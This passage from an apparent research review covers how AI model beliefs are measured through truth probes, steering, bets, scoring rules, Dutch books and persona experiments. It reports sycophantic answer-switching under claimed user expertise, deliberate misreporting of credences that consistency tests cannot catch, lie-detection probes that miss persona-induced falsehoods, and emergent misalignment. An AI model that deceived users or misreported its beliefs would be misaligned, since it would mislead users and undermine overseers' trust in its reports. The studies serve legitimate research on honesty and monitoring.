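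Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn that human labels may not match what a model has learned, and that a probe's output of 0.5 can mean either that the model is unsure or that the probe can't tell. Their method guarantees that its answer will include the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. But "correct" still means the label that people assigned, so the guarantee covers how often the probe agrees with human judgments of the facts, not how often it identifies the model's belief.

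### How general a truth direction is

Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of uniformity requires a model to mark truth the same way in every subject. Ying and colleagues tested this with statements true by definition, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Using Llama 3.3 70B, they trained a probe on each kind of statement and tested it on the others.

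The probes generally transferred well among these five kinds. One of the fictional statements labelled true was "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", so a direction that works for facts about the world may also classify statements that hold only in fiction as true. Such a direction would be more general, but it would be less clearly a marker of what the model represents as real.

The probes failed on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying. They asked the model science questions, then asked again after a user claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and named a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth ranked honest answers above switched ones in only about 55% of comparisons, where 50% is chance. A probe trained on all the data together did well in every case, so the activations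 contained a direction that covered them all.

Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. After these removals, probes trained on one kind of statement still worked for that kind but performed close to chance on the others. A probe's failure to transfer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a general direction, because the probe may have learned a specialised one from its training data.

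It is less clear whether the switched answers were lies. A user's claimed expertise is evidence, so the model may have changed its belief, in which case a truth probe should not flag the new answer. The probe trained on everything could still distinguish switched answers from the rest, but it might have learned to recognise deference to the user.

Later training seems to have increased the separation. Probes trained on other kinds of truth were right in 74% of comparisons on the sycophancy data in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 62% in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 74% to 59%. So a probe that works on a base model may miss some falsehoods in the chat version.

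### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can find information in a model's activations that has no effect on what the model writes. *Not One Belief* (2026) adds that a probe may learn its task from the labels without revealing anything the activations encode. Researchers therefore also change the activations to see whether the output changes. This technique, called steering, adds or subtracts a multiple of the truth direction while the model runs.

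Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes on models' activations, including those of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour, which is evidence for the use criterion. Training the probes on varied data gave directions that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard found the results for attention heads especially encouraging and think these results support attributing beliefs to models on some philosophical accounts. But accuracy does not answer the objection about coincidence, and steering along a direction for "what experts say", rather than for truth, could also change behaviour.

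Other experiments suggest that the best direction for reading is not always the best for steering. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered models just before the end of a statement and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random one. On a standardised scale, the gap between the two effects was 0.439 for their own direction and 0.155 for a common alternative, which is the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. The gap was 0.411 for a third method's direction, although that direction transferred poorly to other subjects.

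When Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, most specialised directions helped. On average they raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered those odds by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a blend useful for monitoring a model, even if the model uses the specialised directions.

The clearest link between a probe's reading and a model's later behaviour comes from models that retract their own answers. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. A model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but say, when asked separately, that she was born in Chicago. They collected wrong answers that conflicted with the model's other answers in this way, along with correct answers,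 and let the model continue writing after each. The models retracted at most about a quarter of the wrong answers.

Yang and Jia then trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on unrelated quiz questions. The probes were poor at predicting which of the models' own answers were right, but much better at predicting which ones the models would retract. Steering the activations at the end of an answer towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, while steering towards "right" made them retract almost none. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B stopped writing immediately after 74% of its answers, but after only 0.2% when steered towards "wrong". Instead, it usually added details such as a birthplace, which gave it a chance to detect the error.

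Steering changed how the models treated an answer, much as a change of belief would. It did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since they retracted both. The probes' predictions about unsteered models strengthen the case, because they show that the same state goes with retraction without any steering. Training can also make this state more accurate. After Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama on examples of correct retraction, it retracted 85% of the wrong answers to one set of questions, up from 26%, and the original probe's readings matched the facts more closely.

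They call the state that the probe reads a "momentary" belief, which can differ from the model's stored knowledge. If we judge by momentary belief, a model that names Hillary Clinton and stands by the answer may simply be mistaken. If we judge by stored knowledge, it has contradicted something it believes, although it may not have used that information when it answered. A person who gives a wrong date and would correct it on reflection has made a slip, which we would not normally call a lie.

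A state that controls retraction may also represent something narrower than truth, such as whether to stand by an answer. *Not One Belief* describes research by Kumaran in which a model first answered a question and later decided whether to give the answer to a user. Its reported confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In Google's Gemma models, activations recorded after the answer encoded the later decision. A model's willingness to commit to an answer can therefore differ from the answer's accuracy, and a probe might detect either.

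### Why outputs and probes disagree

A model's output can disagree with a probe for reasons other than lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with those of linear probes on three sets of questions, and sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while a probe gives "no" as the likelier answer.

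In what they call confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the model does better on some questions and the probe does better on others. They reserve "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where both are confident and only the probe is right. They say this pattern is necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

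In most disagreements, the probe, the model's output or both were uncertain. Confident disagreements of the "deceptive" kind were common only on CREAK, a set of true and false statements where GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's only 71.0%. On school science questions, GPT-J scored 84.1% and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities scored 90.5%. The output must therefore have contained some information that the probe missed, which would be surprising if the probe were reading a complete record of the model's beliefs.

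Probes also have an unfair advantage because they learn from many labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the same kind of examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets. So part of the gap in accuracy between a model and a probe may come from how well each has learned the test.

Suppose an assistant affirms the myth about the Great Wall with a probability of 0.95, while a probe gives the claim a 0.45 chance of being true. The probe's reading is too uncertain to show a contrary belief, so Liu and colleagues would call this a confabulation. A reading of 0.02 would be better evidence of a lie, but only if the probe measures what the model takes to be true. The probe might instead have learned to recognise claims that debunking articles reject.

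## Belief as what guides choices and bets

Besides questioning a model or reading its activations, researchers can look at what it chooses when the best choice depends on whether a claim is true. This approach is close to interpretationism. Philosophers and economists have tried to infer people's credences from their choices since the 1920s, often by offering them bets.

### How bets and scoring rules reveal a credence

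Someone who would rather win a dollar if P is true than a dollar if Q is true thinks P is more likely, but this choice doesn't show how likely they think either claim is. To measure that, an experimenter can offer a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing otherwise. For someone with a credence of 0.7 in the claim, the ticket is worth $0.70 on average, so they should buy it at $0.65 and refuse it at $0.75. The highest price they would pay, in dollars, is their credence.

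A scoring rule asks for the number directly and makes honesty pay. Under the rule that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, someone who reports a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. A person whose real credence is 0.7 therefore expects

0.7 × (1 − (1 − x)²) + 0.3 × (1 − x²)

which is 0.79 for reporting 0.7, 0.75 for reporting 0.5, and 0.70 for reporting 1. No other report does as well as 0.7. The squares are essential. If the rule simply paid x for a true claim and 1 − x for a false one, the same person would expect 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.70 from reporting 1, so exaggerating would pay.

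Bets and scoring rules are closely related. Suppose an experimenter picks the ticket's price at random between 0 and 1, and a person with credence c buys it whenever the price is below x. The person expects to gain cx − x²/2. Under the scoring rule, the expected payment for reporting x is 1 − c plus twice that amount. Reporting x is therefore like promising to buy at every price below x.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this relation to compare the probabilities that models report with the points at which their decisions switch from no to yes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 nearly always had a single switch point, and that point matched the reported probability more closely than it did in Llama 4 or Qwen 3.6.

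### The payment objection

Both methods assume that the bettor will receive the money and wants it. Herrmann and Levinstein's objection that a model cannot collect its winnings therefore applies to both. They add that a model might not care about money even if it had a bank account.

One reply is that a model may act as if it wanted the winnings because its instructions tell it to. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study, models were told to maximise a fictional currency and shown a running score. The coins made little difference to accuracy, but bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, while very small bets were much less reliable. This doesn't show that the models wanted coins, since a model that was just following an instruction to bet sensibly would do the same, but bets made for that reason may be enough to measure belief.

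Scoring rules are less useful for making models honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that they reward honesty, whereas we want models to be honest even when no reward depends on it, as in most conversations with users. A model might report its credence accurately to earn coins and then lie to the next user. But a researcher who had measured the credence with bets could compare it with what the model told the user.

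### Testing reports without assuming what a model wants

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, answer the payment objection differently, without assuming what the model wants. For each case, they ask the model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. They then check whether any roughly rational agent who held those probabilities could have made those decisions. Such an agent tends to choose what it expects to be better, but it can be somewhat random. It can have almost any preferences, as long as they depend only on the action and the true state of affairs, and not on other details of the case. Otherwise, odd preferences could explain any behaviour.

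Their first condition is sufficiency: a reported belief should contain all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decisions. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If 20 of those 40 are ill but only 10 of the other 60, the decisions contain information that the reports left out. Sufficiency requires that

P(ill | report, decision) = P(ill | report)

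An agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would meet this condition, because its decisions would carry no information about the illness. Yamin and colleagues therefore add monotonicity, which requires choices to shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill as the reported probability rises. They prove that a model's reports and decisions that meet both conditions could have come from a roughly rational agent who believed the reports.

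One study tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. Two tasks used patient data on heart disease and diabetes, and the other two used an expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children. In each case the language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, though often by a small margin. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at high effort, and by 15% for Llama. Choices clearly satisfied monotonicity in nine combinations and clearly violated it in only one, Llama on the fever task.

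Yamin and colleagues also told the models that their reports would be scored by squared error, as in the rule above. For every model except Llama, this changed the reports about as much as asking again did. Perhaps these models were already reporting what they believed, or perhaps the promised score gave them no incentive to do so.

Making no assumptions about preferences limits what the tests can detect. A model that halved every credence before reporting it would pass both tests, because its reported 0.2 would carry the same information as an honest 0.4 and its choices would still change in the right direction. Yamin and colleagues accept that their tests cannot rule out deliberate misreporting. Passing them means only that the decisions do not contradict the reports. To detect the halving, a researcher would have to tell the model what each outcome is worth and check the credence at which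 it acts.

### Predicting many answers from one hidden number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) state the payoffs and ask whether a single degree of belief can predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. If it can, they argue, it is useful to describe the model as having beliefs, whatever goes on inside it.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

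For every case, they asked 16 questions in separate conversations, and the model could reason before answering each. Three questions asked how likely the claim was: one wanted a number, one a verbal rating and one a range. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 put the same kind of decision in three forms, at four levels of risk. At one level, for example, the three forms were:

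- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%
- accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not
- decide about screening when missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy person

If the model's credence is c, the bet gains 4c − (1 − c) on average, which is positive when c is above 0.2. The other two forms have the same threshold, so a model that follows its instructions should give the same answer to all three.

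Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, that stands for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision they used the formula

log(P(yes) / P(no)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

where α and β are fitted separately for each question. Together they set how high z must be before yes becomes more likely than no, and β sets how sharply the answer changes there. Because β must be positive, a stronger belief never makes "yes" less likely. Such restrictions matter because a single number could encode any behaviour if its relation to the answers were free to take any form.

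They fitted the formulas on some cases and tested them on others. They worked out z from the model's three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure, concordance, is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so 0.5 is chance. For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or using more flexible curves did not improve the predictions.

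Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the predictions carried over to new settings. They fitted the formulas on two of the three forms of decision and predicted the third, then did the same with domains, and then with both at once. The predictions still put nearly all pairs in the right order for the most capable models, but became much less accurate for weaker ones. Weaker models also often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form, though this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. A weak model that calls a claim 60% likely and turns down a good bet on it might therefore have a degree of belief but convert it into numbers and choices inconsistently.

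For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. When such a model has no reason to mislead, asking it for a probability is nearly as good as inferring its belief from many decisions.

Smolin and Wilder also tested how far a belief forms while the model reasons. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning in five separate conversations and asked for a probability in each. With 30 cases per domain, this gave 750 answers for each model in each domain. Typically, about half the variation in a model's answers about a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

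Answers also predicted decisions when the two followed different pieces of reasoning, but usually less well than when they followed the same one. Comparing a report with a decision from another conversation can therefore make a model look inconsistent when it has only reached a different conclusion. This might explain some of the sufficiency failures in the medical tests, since Yamin and colleagues took the reports and the decisions from separate conversations.

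Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. Their test, like other tests of answers, cannot detect a consistent pretence. The hidden number might also track what the model expects a competent doctor to think rather than the model's own view.

### When choices contradict stated confidence

Other experiments have found much larger gaps between what models say and what they do. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's confidence, then showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. If a model thought an event 60% likely and the market's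 figure was 40%, it should have bet on the event.

In every condition, each model bet on the side that its stated confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the opposite side in a majority of cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they could do the arithmetic. Seeing the market's figure might reasonably have moved a model's credence towards it, which would explain a smaller bet better than a bet on the opposite side. The models also chose sides fairly consistently when the researchers changed the goal of the betting, so their bets followed some pattern, though a different one from their reported confidence.

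Pal and colleagues also tested whether models update their credences properly. They showed a model some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. For six of the seven models, the probability after seeing all the measurements predicted the diagnosis less well than the earlier probability. But the models had to answer with a single letter, whose probability measured belief, so they could not reason first, as Smolin and Wilder's models could.

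The way researchers measure confidence can reverse a result. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfectly consistent, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 on a set of short factual questions when the researchers measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed. It scored −0.89 when they used the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers.

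Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for such gaps. The measurements may miss the belief the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence behind its choices. They think both are probably partly true. The strong results from Smolin and Wilder make the second explanation less likely for newer models, at least on simple decisions about a described case. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often gave useful estimates of their own confidence and still answered too readily when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty.

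Training can narrow the gap between the probabilities a model states and the choices it makes. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues gave six small models decisions such as whether to offer support to a student who might drop out. If unnecessary support costs 100 and missing a dropout costs 1,000, the model should offer support whenever its credence in a dropout is at least 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 0.09. The models often made choices that didn't fit the probability they had just stated, and they changed that probability when only the costs had changed.

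The researchers then fine-tuned each model to keep the probability it had given before seeing any costs, and to choose accordingly. The models became much more consistent, including in subjects and forms of decision absent from their training. However, the training treated the model's report as the correct belief. If that report had been insincere, the model would have learned to act on it, and under an account of belief based on choices, the reported number might then have to count as the model's belief.

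### Dutch books

Bets can also show that a set of credences is incoherent. Suppose a model will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 unit if p is true, and 0.55 for one that pays 1 unit if p is false. Someone who sells it both tickets collects 1.15 and pays out 1, so the model loses 0.15 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of credences allows no Dutch book if and only if it obeys the laws of probability.

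*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence as the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against a model, divided by the total face value of the tickets. In the example, this is 0.15/2, or 0.075. It is also the smallest change that would make the credences coherent, since lowering each by 0.075 gives 0.525 and 0.475, which add up to 1.

They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked, in separate conversations, about all 14 events that can be built from these ranges, excluding the impossible and certain events. In one incoherent set of answers, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave 0.8167 to the return falling in either one. The two separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor could buy a bet on each range and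 sell a bet on the combination at a profit.

Averaged over 100 combinations of stock and date, the guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence.

Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt contained an irrelevant remark. In two of the remarks with the largest effects, the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70%, or said they felt optimistic. Random variation was not the main cause, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in a single prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model could produce a coherent set of probabilities, but did not keep the same one across conversations.

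Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent. They also point out that a model's responses may not correspond to its "true" beliefs at all.

### From described cases to disputed claims

Most of these experiments use a case described in the prompt, such as a patient, a game or a stock. The model is uncertain because the description leaves something out, and it works out an estimate as it reads. When a claim is disputed in the training corpus, any uncertainty comes from conflicting documents in the training data. A model could handle incomplete evidence about a patient coherently and still affirm or deny the myth about the Great Wall depending on whether the question more closely resembles documents that repeat the myth or documents that correct it.

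In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) proves that a perfect text predictor would be open to this kind of Dutch book. Suppose half the writers in a corpus say the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and half deny it, and each group has a typical style. If believers wrote 80% of the texts in the first style and deniers wrote 80% of those in the second, the best predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in the first style and 0.2 in the second. A bettor could buy a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, using the second style to get it from the model for 0.2, then sell it back for 0.8 using the first style. The bettor would gain 0.6 whether or not the wall is visible. More data or a larger model would not help, because the model is predicting its corpus correctly.

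An author's style is evidence of what that author will say, so one could object that the model is not being irrational. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that a user's wording is no evidence about the wall. The Dutch book therefore shows that the model's prediction of what an author would write is not a credence about the wall. This applies only to models trained purely to predict text.

In Dragonevskiy's experiments, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were nearly coherent within one question format, but a bettor could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by combining bets across formats and negations. Training against a simulated bettor cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, near-perfect coherence came with almost complete confidence on most questions, so some of that coherence may have been the dogmatic kind that Andrews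 and Sarkar describe.

Smolin and Wilder's three forms of decision don't test for this problem, because they change how the prompt states the payoffs and not what kind of author seems to be writing. A researcher could adapt their method by using 500 disputed claims as the cases and also varying the style of the questions. Each decision would have to depend on whether the claim is true. For "Moderate drinking lengthens life", the researcher could ask the model whether to fund a trial that will pay off only if the claim is true. Asking what to tell a patient would be a worse test, since a cautious assistant might advise against drinking even if it had a high credence in the claim.

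Disputed claims also limit which methods researchers can use. Scoring rules and the sufficiency test both require someone to establish whether the claim is true. Dutch books and the search for a hidden number require only the model's answers, so researchers can use them while experts still disagree. A researcher could instead offer the model a bet on what an expert panel will conclude in 2040, but that would measure its credence about the panel's conclusion rather than about the claim.

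Experts agree that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, but even on this question a model can win bets by predicting the experimenter's verdict, without having any belief about the wall. Asking the model to plan a photography session on the Moon would be a better test, because a plan to photograph the wall would fail even if everyone who read the plan believed the myth.

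## Whether the model, its character or the conversation holds the belief

If a model planned to photograph the Great Wall from the Moon, the plan would be evidence of a belief that the wall is visible from there. That belief could belong to the model's weights, to the assistant character that normally answers users, to any character the model plays, or to a single conversation. Documents that contradict each other usually have different authors, and a model can write as any of them. The same model might include the wall in its plan when a user tells it to speak as a believer in the myth, and leave it out otherwise.

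### Four candidates

The weights are the obvious candidate for what holds the belief, because they contain everything the model has learned and stay the same from one user to the next. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists three objections from the philosopher David Chalmers: a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs. The last objection is especially strong when the training text contradicts itself, since a model that can write as both the cartoonist and the astronaut will affirm and deny the same claim.

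Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to something tied to the memory of one conversation, which he calls a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs. It can't be a piece of hardware, because a company may send successive messages to different servers, and one chip may handle many conversations at once. The interpretationists Goldstein and Lederman (2025) also attribute beliefs to the model as it runs in a single conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, they think its behaviour is predictable if we assume that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to reach whatever goals the prompt sets. Smolin and Wilder's branching test is another reason to treat conversations separately, because separate pieces of reasoning led to different credences.

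The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little to make a lasting believer. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores numbers for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, this gives the 101st token 64,000 links to the 100 earlier tokens (8 in each of 80 layers for each earlier token), and each link carries 128 numbers. Some of the information carried this way resembles a plan. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", its activations represented the final word, "rabbit", before it began the line.

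A different model can't use these stored numbers. If a company switches models in the middle of a conversation, the new model has to read the transcript and compute its own. Chalmers would still count the conversation as one believer, but Beckmann and Butlin think a second mind takes over. If the first model had affirmed the myth about the Great Wall, the second might be continuing from an answer it would never have given.

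The assistant persona is more stable than a conversation, because the same character appears in millions of them. Marks and colleagues think that later training makes a model more likely to take on this persona than the many others it learned from its corpus. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found evidence of the persona in the activations of several models. They had the models play 275 kinds of character and looked for the direction along which the activations differed most. The assistant was at one end, with teachers and librarians, and ghosts and demons were at the other. In a long conversation about its own experience, one model drifted away from the assistant's end and began to say that it was conscious. It stopped when the researchers kept its activations near that end.

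Beckmann and Butlin take such results to mean that a persona could be a believer. It might exist only within one conversation, or it might be the same believer wherever the model adopts it. They also tested what makes a persona last. After a conversation like the one above, all ten of Qwen3 32B's answers to "who are you?" described it as a "ghost in the machine". When they shifted the stored numbers for its earlier replies towards the assistant persona, leaving the text unchanged, all ten answers described it as a language model. The persona therefore depended partly on what the model had stored earlier in the conversation, which makes the two candidates hard to separate.

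Not every character would qualify as a believer. Beckmann and Butlin describe a persona as a stable set of dispositions that recurs in different contexts, whereas a model playing Charles Darwin is only adding a shallow role on top of a persona. Shanahan's account of chatbots as role-players could imply that there is no believer, because the model is unlike an agent and the characters are too short-lived to count.

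### The truthful-persona hypothesis

A model that has to predict contradictory documents might distinguish between their writers as well as their claims. In 2023, researchers proposed that models group the writers in their training text into more and less truthful personas. Careful writers tend to be right about many subjects and may share a recognisable style. If a model detects that style, it can favour the true version of a claim even on a subject for which its training text included nothing by those writers.

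The researchers found that a probe could predict whether a model's answer would be true from its activations for the question, before it had written anything. This would be expected if the model first settled on a kind of speaker, though the probe might also work by recognising hard questions. They also fine-tuned a model on true answers, which made it more truthful about unrelated subjects. Learning that blood type does not affect personality gives a model no facts about the climate, but it may teach the model to answer as a truthful speaker would. In a third experiment, on artificial arithmetic texts, models extended truthfulness to new cases only if the truthful authors had enough in common to form a group.

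In later work, Ravfogel and colleagues trained tiny models that developed a truth direction simply because true statements tended to appear together, and Marks and colleagues extended the idea from truthfulness to whole characters. If the hypothesis is right, a truth direction may partly mark what a reliable kind of author would write. Changing the character a model plays might then change a truth probe's output.

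### Speaking as a scholar of 1500

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models affirmed between 41% and 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. Truth probe readings for these claims also shifted towards "true".

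Ghosh tested whether the models had temporarily come to believe the claims and answered accordingly. If the persona's effect worked through the truth directions, removing them from the activations should have undone it, but the effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. Suppose that a persona raised the share of falsehoods a model affirmed from 5% to 65%. A 13% reduction in that effect would leave the share at about 57%. A probe placed where the model produces its answer accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect, even though its readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers.

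By Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, the shift in the probes is poor evidence of sincere belief, because the models barely relied on those directions when they answered. But the experiment does not show that the models secretly took the claims to be false. A model might represent truth in some way that a linear probe misses, or in several directions at once, as Ying and colleagues found. Ghosh is fairly confident about the persona's effect but less sure of the mechanism. The result is also a problem for lie detectors, since a probe that moves with the persona may not flag falsehoods that the persona leads a model to state. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* gives a similar warning about probes for traits such as assertiveness, which models encode differently under different personas.

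Sturgeon and colleagues measured how deeply a character's beliefs take hold. They wrote a false claim into the conversation as if the model had said it, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model defended the claim. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. Their probe scores are scaled so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of fine-tuning.

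| Fine-tuning | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written description of a character's outlook, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in general. The emergent misalignment row covers different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

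The model that learned from 300 answers passed for its character in 98% of identity checks but rarely stood by the character's false beliefs. As Darwin, it asserted that a luminiferous aether carries light, but when challenged it withdrew the claim and said the question was beyond its competence. This may be a sign of shallow belief, but a modest naturalist might also have responded this way.

The probe scores also need caution. The falsehoods that a character would have believed averaged 0.43 after this training, so they must have averaged about 0.38 before it. That was already well above the scores of ordinary false statements, perhaps because these falsehoods sound plausible.

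### Truth readings that change during a conversation

A model can also slip into a character without an instruction to play one. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. They then measured how well it separated them at different points in a conversation, using

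margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q, and Σ adds up the differences over all the questions. If the right answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores change places, it subtracts 3.

Their first probe failed an easy test. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers, the probe scored wrong answers to other questions as right. It had apparently learned to recognise the answer expected in context. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, so that it had to find something that stayed the same when they told the model to reverse its answers.

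Even the improved probe's readings reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model's side of the script began by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ended by claiming to be a god. The researchers presented these lines to Gemma as its earlier replies, though it had not written them. The margin for questions about chakras became negative, while the margin for basic science stayed roughly the same. Gemma's answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The readings hardly moved after a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the user had openly requested as a story.

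In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched as Gemma took each side. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing roles and had not changed its beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin cite the same work as evidence that a model's representation of truth depends on its persona, which would support the view that personas hold beliefs. The debate script supports Lampinen and colleagues, since a view that reverses with every turn is hardly a belief. The chakra conversation is less clear because the change built up and lasted. The researchers tested only a few conversations. They also read the activations after each answer, so they could not tell whether these representations had caused the model's answers.

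### Teaching a model what "Qwen3" believes

If a model only predicts what its assistant character would say, it should reproduce that character's mistakes even when the model has learned the correct answer. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents that take a chosen claim for granted. The claim had the form "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". For instance, about 20,000 documents described Qwen3 as wrongly believing that lipoic acid plays no part in how a certain enzyme works. The researchers then asked about Qwen3's belief and about the enzyme itself, using prompts that called the model Qwen3, called it Claude, asked it to role-play Qwen3, or gave it no name.

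Under every prompt, the model reported that Qwen3 held the false belief. It stated the false claim as fact more often when the prompt called it Qwen3 rather than Claude, and most often when told to role-play Qwen3. The effect was much weaker for claims that could hurt a user, such as the claim that a toxic gas forms only at high temperatures. It disappeared when the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them.

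A related test checked whether the model would hide knowledge that its character shouldn't have. The researchers taught the model facts from 2025 and also taught it that Qwen3's knowledge ends in 2024. The model rarely hid these facts. It declined to answer questions about them 5% of the time as Qwen3, 2% as Claude and 17% when role-playing Qwen3.

The researchers regard this as mostly a negative result because they had expected the model to adopt the false beliefs much more strongly. They think it is usually better to describe the model as Qwen3 itself than as a separate predictor behind that character. Even the moderate effect may instead arise because the model treats the words "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act like the Qwen3 it has read about.

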